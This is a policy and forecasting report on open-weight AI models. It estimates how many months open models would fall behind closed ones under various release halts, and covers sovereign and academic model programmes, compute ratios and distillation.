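National policy currently favours all the American companies. The US government debated a ban over the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Officials who worry about American businesses depending on Chinese models have a good reason not to restrict domestic alternatives. But the policy could change if an American open model became dangerous enough for the Commerce Department to order its developer not to publish it.

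New releases should at least attract users quickly. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open models get far more adoption than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even when the Chinese ones come out first. He thinks complicated licences are an unnecessary risk for companies that want adoption. Ergo has its own licence, so developers may prefer to build on Beam or Inkling 2 Small if those models are good enough.

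### The best model left after a Chinese halt

The day after a halt, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be the best downloadable model, but Ergo would be the best from a company still releasing weights. By Raschka's measure, Ergo lagged by almost six months in early December.

Ergo's other results are consistent with this. In Amazon's table, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in late April, on all twelve tests and trailed Claude Fable 5.2 on all but one. The gap with Fable 5.2 is widest on very long tasks. In one of Amazon's internal tests, Ergo completed 20.5% of these, compared with 72.6% for Fable 5.2 and 7.3% for GPT-5.5. Six months is therefore a reasonable estimate for general use, but the gap is much larger for someone who needs a model to work alone for many hours.

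Amazon was probably about four weeks behind Chinese developers, a smaller lag than these figures suggest. Raschka puts the Chinese and American leaders about three months apart, because closed models took 84 days to get from Ergo's level to Kimi K3.1 Pro's. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably the first Chinese open model as good as Ergo, and Moonshot published it only 27 days before Amazon published Ergo. Raschka's figures imply that the earlier Kimi K3 was weaker than Ergo, since closed models had reached Kimi K3's level by 23 April but did not reach Ergo's until 9 June.

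The estimate depends heavily on Amazon. Lambert placed Muse Spark Open, the strongest American open model in October, behind Kimi K3. By the same reckoning, it was more than seven months behind the closed frontier in early December. If Amazon had kept Ergo closed, users would have had to rely on Muse Spark Open, Mistral Large 4 or Inkling 2 Small.

Amazon is the strongest candidate to take over, but its next model would first have to beat Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon has not said when its next model will come out or whether it will be open.

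## Publicly funded, academic and sovereign models as a fallback

No model from a public programme is close to replacing Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo. The strongest, South Korea's Motif 3, was nine to ten months behind the best closed models in early December 2026, compared with almost six months for Ergo. The best-known academic models are probably more than two years behind, but several come with the training data and code that most commercial developers withhold.

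### Who pays for them

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, trains the Olmo models. Its newest main model, Olmo 3.1 32B, dates from December 2025. In October 2026 Ai2 announced new software for training large mixture-of-experts models (Ai2, 2026), but by November it had not announced a larger Olmo.

Switzerland's Apertus comes from two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Version 1.5, which CSCS (2026) announced on 24 July, handles images and audio as well as text. The European Union supports OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres with a budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS's *OpenEuroLLM*. By March the group had released only small reference models for research. It promised a model with 8 billion parameters, then a larger one, in *First year progress and next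 steps* (2026), but neither release has been confirmed. A separate European project released *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) in February with its weights, data and code.

Other governments pay national companies or institutes to build what they call sovereign models, which the country can control itself:

- South Korea started a competition in June 2025 to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.
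- The United Arab Emirates has the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, which publishes the K2 models (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2).
- India chose the start-up Sarvam in April 2025 to train a national model, as part of a programme worth about $1.2 billion. How its models now compare with the frontier is unconfirmed.
- Singapore adapts other developers' models to South-East Asian languages under the name Sea-Lion.

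### How far behind they are

The table estimates training computation with the rule of thumb used earlier, which leaves out reinforcement learning. The scores are from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but Olmo's score may come from an older version of the index than the two Korean models' scores. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Training operations | Funding | Published | Score | Lag in early December 2026 |
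|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 (South Korea) | 314 billion (13.2 billion) | about 1.0 × 10^24 | – | weights, technical report | 47 | 9 to 10 months |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom, South Korea) | 688 billion | – | about $30 million of chip time for six months | – | 35 | more than 9 months |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think (Ai2) | 32 billion | about 1.1 × 10^24 | $152 million over five years for Ai2's open models | weights, data, code | 13.9 | more than 21 months |
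| Apertus 70B (Switzerland, first version) | 70 billion | about 6.3 × 10^24 | – | weights, data, code | – | about 39 months |
| OpenEuroLLM reference models | 2 billion | about 4.8 × 10^22 | €37.4 million for the whole project | weights, data, code | – | – |

The Korean scores come from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). Motif 3 scored 47, which falls between the June scores of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro (44) and GLM-5.2 (51). yaroslavvb estimates that closed models first reached those two levels on about 17 February and 5 March, so Motif 3 was about six months behind closed models when its score came out in August. The index had shifted a little by then, since Willison (2026) reported a score of 53 for GLM-5.2, but subtracting two points from Motif 3's score still leaves it between the two Chinese models' June scores.

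This may underestimate the lag. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 that August, five points more than Motif 3, but only 20 on the October version of the index, which relies more on private questions. Motif 3's score on the new version is unconfirmed. During the competition, some people accused the Korean teams of tuning their models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*).

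LLMBase's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* lists a score of 13.9 for Olmo, which allows only a minimum estimate of how far it lags behind closed models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 35 by February 2025, according to Artificial Analysis, so closed models passed Olmo's level more than 21 months ago, and probably much earlier. Olmo is far better at some tasks than others. It solved 77.3% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition but none of the tasks in a hard test of command-line work.

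The only estimate of how far Apertus trails the best models is an expert's guess. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it launched in September 2025. That would make it roughly as good as GPT-4, which led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023. Another 15 months have passed since the launch, so the original version would now be about 39 months behind. Version 1.5 is better, but even if it gained a full year on the original, it would still be about 27 months behind.

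Training compute explains little of the difference between these models. Motif Technologies, a start-up with a small research staff, used about as much as Ai2, about a sixth as much as the Swiss team, and about a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Motif 3* reports that the company's model scores higher than V4-Pro on command-line tasks, 74.9 to 64.0, but answers fewer factual questions correctly, 30.1% to 42.9%. Motif's model has a fifth as many parameters, so it probably has less room to store facts.

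### Trained from scratch or built on foreign weights

If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, a national programme that trains its own base model could continue, unlike one that adapts a Chinese model.

In January, South Korea's ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the country's largest technology companies, from its competition after it emerged that the company's model used an image-reading component with weights from Qwen. The Emirati institute built its first K2 Think model on Qwen2.5 but trained the base model for K2 Think V2 itself. India's Sarvam had likewise built an earlier model, Sarvam-M, on one from Mistral.

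Singapore is the clearest case of dependence. However, Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed hardly affects it, because the Qwen-based version of AI Singapore's Sea-Lion v4 has only 32 billion parameters and Alibaba still publishes models of about that size. If Alibaba closed its small models too, AI Singapore could fall back on Apertus, which it has already used to build a version of Sea-Lion, but it would be starting from a much weaker model.

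Even programmes that train from scratch use other developers' work. Motif 3 adapts DeepSeek's published methods for attention, connections between layers and predicting several tokens at once. Ai2 trained Olmo 3's base model itself, but trained the finished model partly on outputs from stronger open and closed models. If Chinese developers stopped their releases, these programmes would have fewer new methods and models to learn from.

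### The case for public money

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo until he left Ai2 this year, has made the best-known American proposal. His ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project calls for at least one American laboratory with more than 10,000 leading-edge chips for training open models. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, 10,000 chips would cost about $260 million a year.

Lambert's reasons concern science as much as competition from China. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he argues that society has long relied on neutral researchers to explain new technologies, and that this becomes harder as AI research moves inside companies. He also thinks China could become the global home of AI research within a few years, because research is centered wherever ideas are accessible and spread quickly.

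The US National Science Foundation has taken a step towards this. In 2025 it and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million over five years, with $77 million coming from Nvidia. That is about $30 million a year, less than an eighth of what Lambert's laboratory would spend on chips. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) makes an economic argument for the award. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. A public laboratory can publish the kind of failed experiments that a company might keep secret, so other teams don't have to use computing time repeating them.

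The case for public funding is stronger for research than for a frontier model, at least in the United States. Amazon, Meta and Reflection now publish weights for models far ahead of Olmo, at no cost to taxpayers, but none of them publishes everything needed to train its models again. If these companies stopped releasing weights, a public laboratory with recent experience would be useful, but it would start far behind them.

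### Cost, talent and slow decisions

Public budgets look large compared with the cost of a final training run, but much less so compared with the cost of a whole project. The earlier estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro's final run was $38 million. If exploratory work makes up 82% of the project's cost, the total would be about $210 million, more than Ai2's entire five-year award. OpenEuroLLM has more than 10 million GPU hours on four supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025), while Reflection used about seven million chip-hours, on newer chips, for a single stage of Beam's training.

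South Korea plans to spend much more, putting 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a separate programme for frontier models from March 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). That would pay for about 16 projects of Kimi's size, so funding need not be what limits South Korea.

Talent may be harder to keep. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and several leading researchers have left for Microsoft. GeekWire links the researchers' departures to a change at Ai2's main funder, which now prefers applied uses of AI to building expensive foundation models. The change does not affect the National Science Foundation award. Lambert thinks fully open methods for the later stages of training are about as far behind as they have ever been, and are falling further behind.

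Governments also move slowly. Ai2 won its award in August 2025, but the new chips didn't come online until May 2026. Between those dates, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 (GPT-5) to 161 (GPT-5.5 Pro). South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has asked whether a competition designed a year and a half ago still makes sense when AI changes every three to six months. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to set clearer goals for the new programme, because the frontier will be different next year.

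The Korean competition shows that a public programme can reward qualities other than capability. Motif 3 had the highest index score of the four entrants in August, 16 points above LG's model, and the ministry called it the best model from outside the United States and China. But the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 marks, so Motif's 16-point lead became about four marks, and the company did worse on usability. This scoring is reasonable for choosing a model for Korean offices but poorly suited to choosing a successor to Kimi. Motif 3 is still available under the MIT licence.

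### Security once a public model catches up

Nobody has had to ask whether Olmo or Apertus is too dangerous to publish. But if a public model came near the frontier, the government paying for it would have to answer the same questions about hacking and biology that V4.1-Pro raises.

South Korea may be the first to face this. Bae says the country needs the frontier programme partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. A model good enough to defend Korean networks could probably also attack other networks. It is unconfirmed whether the government will publish the weights of the models it pays for. The government would have less commercial reason to do so than Moonshot or Z.ai, which need foreign users to notice them.

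Full openness would make it slightly easier to restore skills that a developer had filtered out of a model. Outsiders have to guess what is missing when Moonshot removes security data from training, but a laboratory that publishes its data and code also shows exactly what it filtered out.

### What weaker models still provide

People could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro after Chinese developers stopped releasing frontier weights, so Apertus and Olmo would not give them a more capable model. Apertus and Olmo are valuable for what Kimi's weights alone cannot provide.

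Researchers need the training data to find out why a model behaves as it does. Yuan He, formerly of the University of Oxford, used Olmo to study how a name's frequency in the training data affects which facts the model accepts. Nobody outside Moonshot could do the same with Kimi. Olmo, Apertus and the Emirati K2-V2 all score 89 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, the highest score of any model.

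Some public bodies also need to know what went into a model. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, including its migration office's personal files, without sending them to a commercial provider. But Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for a service answering citizens' questions, had not used the model in any client project because the agency thought it wasn't ready.

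Openness also limited the data available to the Swiss team, which used only public data that it could account for and that met copyright requirements. This excluded material that commercial developers may use. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that the restriction affects performance.

The data and code matter most over a longer period. A downloaded Kimi would gradually become outdated, and its users could train it further but not rebuild it. Anyone with enough chips could use Ai2's or the Swiss team's published data and code to train a new model with current information. The new model would be far weaker than the closed models of the day, but no company or government could stop its users from training another.

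## How far open models would fall under each trigger

If leading developers stopped publishing weights, open models' lag a year later would depend mainly on who was still publishing and how fast they improved. The lag would be about five months if only Alibaba stayed closed, eight if the Chinese government blocked the release of the largest Chinese models, and 16 if every developer stopped publishing. These are this report's own estimates, based on the simple formula below, and their ranges are wide.

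### How to project the lag

Suppose the leaders stop, and the best developer that still publishes weights is *S* months behind the closed frontier. After *t* months:

lag = *S* + (1 − *r*)*t*

Here *r* is the successor's pace relative to the closed frontier. If *r* is 1, the lag stays at *S*. If *r* is 0.8, the lag grows by a fifth of a month every month, so a successor that starts seven months behind is 9.4 months behind after a year (7 + 0.2 × 12). If every developer stops when the lag is four months, *r* is 0 and the lag reaches 16 months after a year. A rule that makes developers wait *d* months before publishing each model adds *d* months to the lag.

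After the halt, the lag would at first grow by a month every month rather than jump straight to *S*, because people could still download the leaders' last models. In the first example, if the lag was four months at the halt, those models would remain the best available for almost four months. The successor would then overtake them at a lag of about 7.8 months, and the formula would apply from that point.

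Real progress is uneven. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer jumps ahead with a breakthrough, then others work out how it was done and catch up. If open releases stopped just before such a jump, users of open models would fall further behind than the formula implies.

### How fast a successor could improve

Moonshot has recently been gaining on the closed frontier. By Raschka's measurements, Kimi K3 matched the level closed models had reached on 23 April, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched their level on about 1 September. Moonshot published the two models' weights 100 days apart and covered 131 days of closed-model progress in that time, so its *r* was about 1.3, but two releases are too few to establish a trend.

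Longer trends are less favourable. On scaling01's July trend lines, Moonshot gained 13.8 ECI points a year, almost as many as OpenAI, but Anthropic gained 25, or 18.1 excluding Claude Mythos Preview. Moonshot's *r* is therefore about 0.97 against OpenAI and between 0.55 and 0.76 against Anthropic.

The pace also depends on the task. In Dborin's comparison of 18 benchmarks, open models' lag at coding shrank from 15 months to one or two, while their lag on most of the other benchmarks grew moderately. *r* could therefore be on one side of 1 for programming and on the other for scientific work.

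New American chip rules could slow Moonshot substantially. Since 19 November, the Commerce Department has required licences meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's pace would halve. With *r* initially at 1, a four-month lag would then grow to ten months after a year, even if no open developer stopped releasing weights.

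### What computing power alone predicts

A developer with less computing power can reach the same capability later, once better methods reduce the computing power required. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly this happens. Within three families of Llama models, each trained with the same methods at different sizes, capability on their scale rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of computing power. The best models gained another 0.297 a year that extra computing power could not explain. The computing power needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

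If a developer has a fraction *f* of the compute that the leader used, and the compute needed to match the leader's model falls by a factor of *g* a year, the developer's delay in years is ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*). With a twentieth of the compute and a sixfold yearly fall, the delay is 1.67 years, or about 20 months. With a hundredth of the compute, it is about 31 months.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and the estimate from the Llama 3.1 family alone is about twentyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a lower figure of 3.2 for the factor by which better algorithms reduce the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a science test. That figure doesn't cover training, but it is a useful low case. The table shows the delay in months under each assumption.

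| Yearly fall in compute needed | A fifth of the compute | A ninth | A twentieth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 17 | 23 | 31 | 47 |
| sixfold | 11 | 15 | 20 | 31 |
| twentyfold | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |

Estimates of China's computing power apply to most of these columns. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Liang also said that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. The sixfold figure gives a similar lag, 20 months, for a country with 5% of the compute. But Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports that Liang put the lag at six to 18 months.

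In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one, which would mean a delay of about 15 months. The spending ratio is similar. Cheung and Wang report that China's largest technology companies spent less than $40 billion on AI in 2025, while the four largest in the United States spent at least $350 billion. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a ratio of five to one, which gives a delay of about 11 months.

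All these delays are longer than the lags evaluators have measured. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. At the sixfold rate, even that lag would correspond to having about a third of the compute.

### Why the measured lag is shorter

National totals exaggerate the difference between individual developers. Both countries' chips are spread over many companies and uses, but a model depends on how much computing power one developer can devote to it. The AI Futures Project estimates that OpenAI has 5 to 10% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%. OpenAI therefore has five to ten times as much as DeepSeek, whereas Liang put the ratio between the two countries at twenty. Using the smaller ratio shortens the predicted delay to between 11 and 15 months.

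The calculation also assumes that the leader's computing power stays constant. If it has been growing, the leader had less when it first reached the follower's current level, which shortens the lag. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth in compute spending of 3.7 times a year. If both developers' compute grows that fast while methods improve sixfold a year, their effective compute grows about 22-fold a year (6 × 3.7). A developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute would then be just under 12 months behind, rather than 20. That estimate is probably too optimistic if leaders use much of the new hardware to serve customers, because their training runs would grow more slowly.

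Followers can copy research as well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But Epoch doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Rich laboratories also copy poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their models. Even a company that learns a method on the day a rival releases a model may need three months to train its own.

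Comparing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 gives a rough idea of how much remains to be explained. Epoch's data put the training compute of Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, at 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. At the sixfold rate, Moonshot should have needed about 16 months to match GPT-5, but it came within two ECI points in less than six months. Better methods would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 2.3 in that time, leaving a factor of almost five unexplained. Moonshot may have had unusually good methods, trained for the benchmarks or learned from other companies' models.

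### What distillation contributes

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, could account for much of that factor. Epoch thinks it can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold, though the evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from R1, the savings ranged from severalfold on one science benchmark to more than a hundredfold on a mathematics one. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat comparable open models while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of the method, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving.

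Smaller models also learn less from the same teacher. R1 solved 79.8% of problems on a mathematics competition test. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%. Distillation also cannot fully replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

Chinese developers have certainly used some outputs from American models, but nobody has measured how much they gained. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. *America First* argues that Kimi K3 borrowed something from American models, but that this does not explain all its abilities, since Chinese teams have invented techniques that American laboratories now use. scaling01 found that Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. Distillation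 could explain this, but catching up is also easier than leading, and the index's tests are easy to train for.

The best recent evidence on the importance of distillation comes from attempts to prevent it. The Business Times reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.5, planned for November, partly to improve safeguards against distillation. The new chip rules could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The delay suggests that distillation matters to at least one leading developer, though the claim about the safeguards comes from a single unnamed person.

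If "several times" means three to five, losing distillation entirely would eventually add four to 11 months to a developer's lag. The low figure applies if compute is growing and the factor is three, and the high one if compute is constant and the factor is five. Only part of the added lag would appear in the first year, because developers would keep the models and data they already have.

Closing weights would not by itself end distillation, because a successor could still buy answers from Qwen4-Max through its API. Epoch says about four billion tokens were enough to distil R1. That many tokens would cost $18,000 at Qwen4-Max's output price. Even 100 billion tokens, the amount MiniMax may have collected from Claude, would cost only $450,000. The obstacles would instead be the seller's terms, its monitoring and any reasoning it hid from customers.

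If developers also restricted their APIs to selected customers, successors would lose access to new teacher models. They could still learn from Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights nobody can withdraw, but it would become less useful as their own models approached its level. An American company such as Amazon might be able to negotiate access that a Chinese start-up could not.

A slower closed frontier would also slow developers that depend on it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's own capabilities from those it derives from the United States, including through smuggled chips, distillation and purchased training environments. They single out distillation because it may have a large influence and is relatively easy to prevent. If American developers slowed down and also blocked distillation, *r* might not rise much.

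### Estimates for six cases

The table gives a central estimate for each case, with a range in brackets. All figures are original estimates for general capability and assume that the open frontier is now about four months behind. Each range runs from the result with all the most favourable inputs to the result with all the least favourable ones.

| Case | *S*, months | Pace *r* | Delay *d*, months | Lag after 12 months (own estimate) | Input that matters most |
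|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba alone closes | 4 (3–5) | 0.9 (0.7–1.1) | 0 | 5 (2–9) | Moonshot's pace |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba both close | 4 (3–5) | 0.8 (0.6–1.0) | 0 | 6 (3–10) | Moonshot's pace |
| China refuses licences above its thresholds | 6 (4–8) | 0.8 (0.7–1.0) | 0 | 8 (4–12) | who is left to publish |
| DeepSeek-style tiers bind everywhere | 4 (3–5) | 0.9 (0.7–1.1) | 1 (0.5–3) | 6 (2–12) | how often committees refuse |
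| An incident halts releases worldwide | 4 (3–5) | 0 (0–0.2) | 0 | 16 (13–17) | how long the halt lasts |
| Exclusion applies only in the EU | 6 (4–8) | 0.8 (0.7–1.0) | 0 | 8 (4–12) inside the EU | which developers exclude it |

Alibaba's closure would not change the result, because Moonshot already has the best open model. The central pace of 0.9 balances Moonshot's recent gains against the new limits on its chips. Changing *r* from 0.7 to 1.1 moves the result by almost five months, while changing *S* from three to five moves it by only two.

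If DeepSeek closed too, Moonshot would lose the methods DeepSeek publishes and a rival that pushes it to keep releasing. The pace is 0.1 lower for this reason, but that figure is a guess. The estimate applies only to people who can run a model of Kimi's size, and others would start further behind.

The table's figure for Chinese licensing is based on officials refusing every model above two trillion parameters, whatever its training compute. Amazon's Ergo would then be the best model from a developer still publishing, so *S* is six months. A complete Chinese ban would have much the same effect, because the smaller Chinese models now available are probably weaker than Ergo. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If that is true and Z.ai publishes the weights, *S* under licensing could be closer to four months.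 If officials refused only models that exceeded both reported thresholds, they would probably block none of today's models, and the lag would be about five months.

DeepSeek-style tiers would add little to open models' lag if committees approved most releases after a short review. If they refused every model that advanced the open frontier, *r* would fall to 0 and the lag would reach 16 months, as in a worldwide halt. Developers would more likely remove hacking skills from their models before releasing them. The lag in general capability would then match the estimate in the table, but the lag in hacking, now roughly four to seven months, could grow to between 16 and 19 months.

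After an incident, people could still train the existing weights further, so the table includes a pace of up to 0.2. A six-month halt would increase the lag to about ten months. If developers had kept training during the halt, they could publish their newest models when it ended, and the lag would soon return to about five months. The lag would therefore reach 16 months only if governments or companies kept up the halt for a full year.

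The European estimate assumes that the developers of the largest Chinese models exclude the EU and that Amazon does not. It applies only to users who obey the licences. Users outside the EU would be about five months behind, as in the first case.

Each extra month of lag widens the capability gap by more than the month before, because progress compounds. Ho and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles about every five months. At that rate, if open models were five months behind, the best closed models could complete tasks about twice as long. With a lag of eight months, the tasks could be about three times as long, and with a lag of 16 months, about nine times.

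### Published forecasts

Published forecasts mostly concern the gap between China and the United States, and none of those below assumes that the leading open developers stop releasing weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. Nine months is also the top of the range for the scenario in which Alibaba stops releasing frontier weights, so these pressures could matter more than Alibaba's decision.

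The AI Futures Project forecasts that China will lag by only three to six months despite the fivefold difference in compute, but in its scenario China pools part of its compute in one national project. Such a project could shorten China's lag without helping users of open models, because it would have little commercial reason to publish its weights.

Epoch AI said in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and that it might grow as American companies built larger data centres and used AI to speed up their own research. It also said that how far open models lag in the future depends heavily on which companies keep releasing their weights. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States and other democracies have a commanding lead after tightening chip controls and disrupting distillation. In the other, China is close to the frontier.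 Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from the policies it recommends.

scaling01's trend line for China as a whole had Chinese models matching Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. That already looks too slow. scaling01 rated Claude Fable 5 only one ECI point below Mythos Preview, and by Raschka's measure Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by early November. The two used different indices, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how easily one strong release can upset a forecast made a few months earlier.
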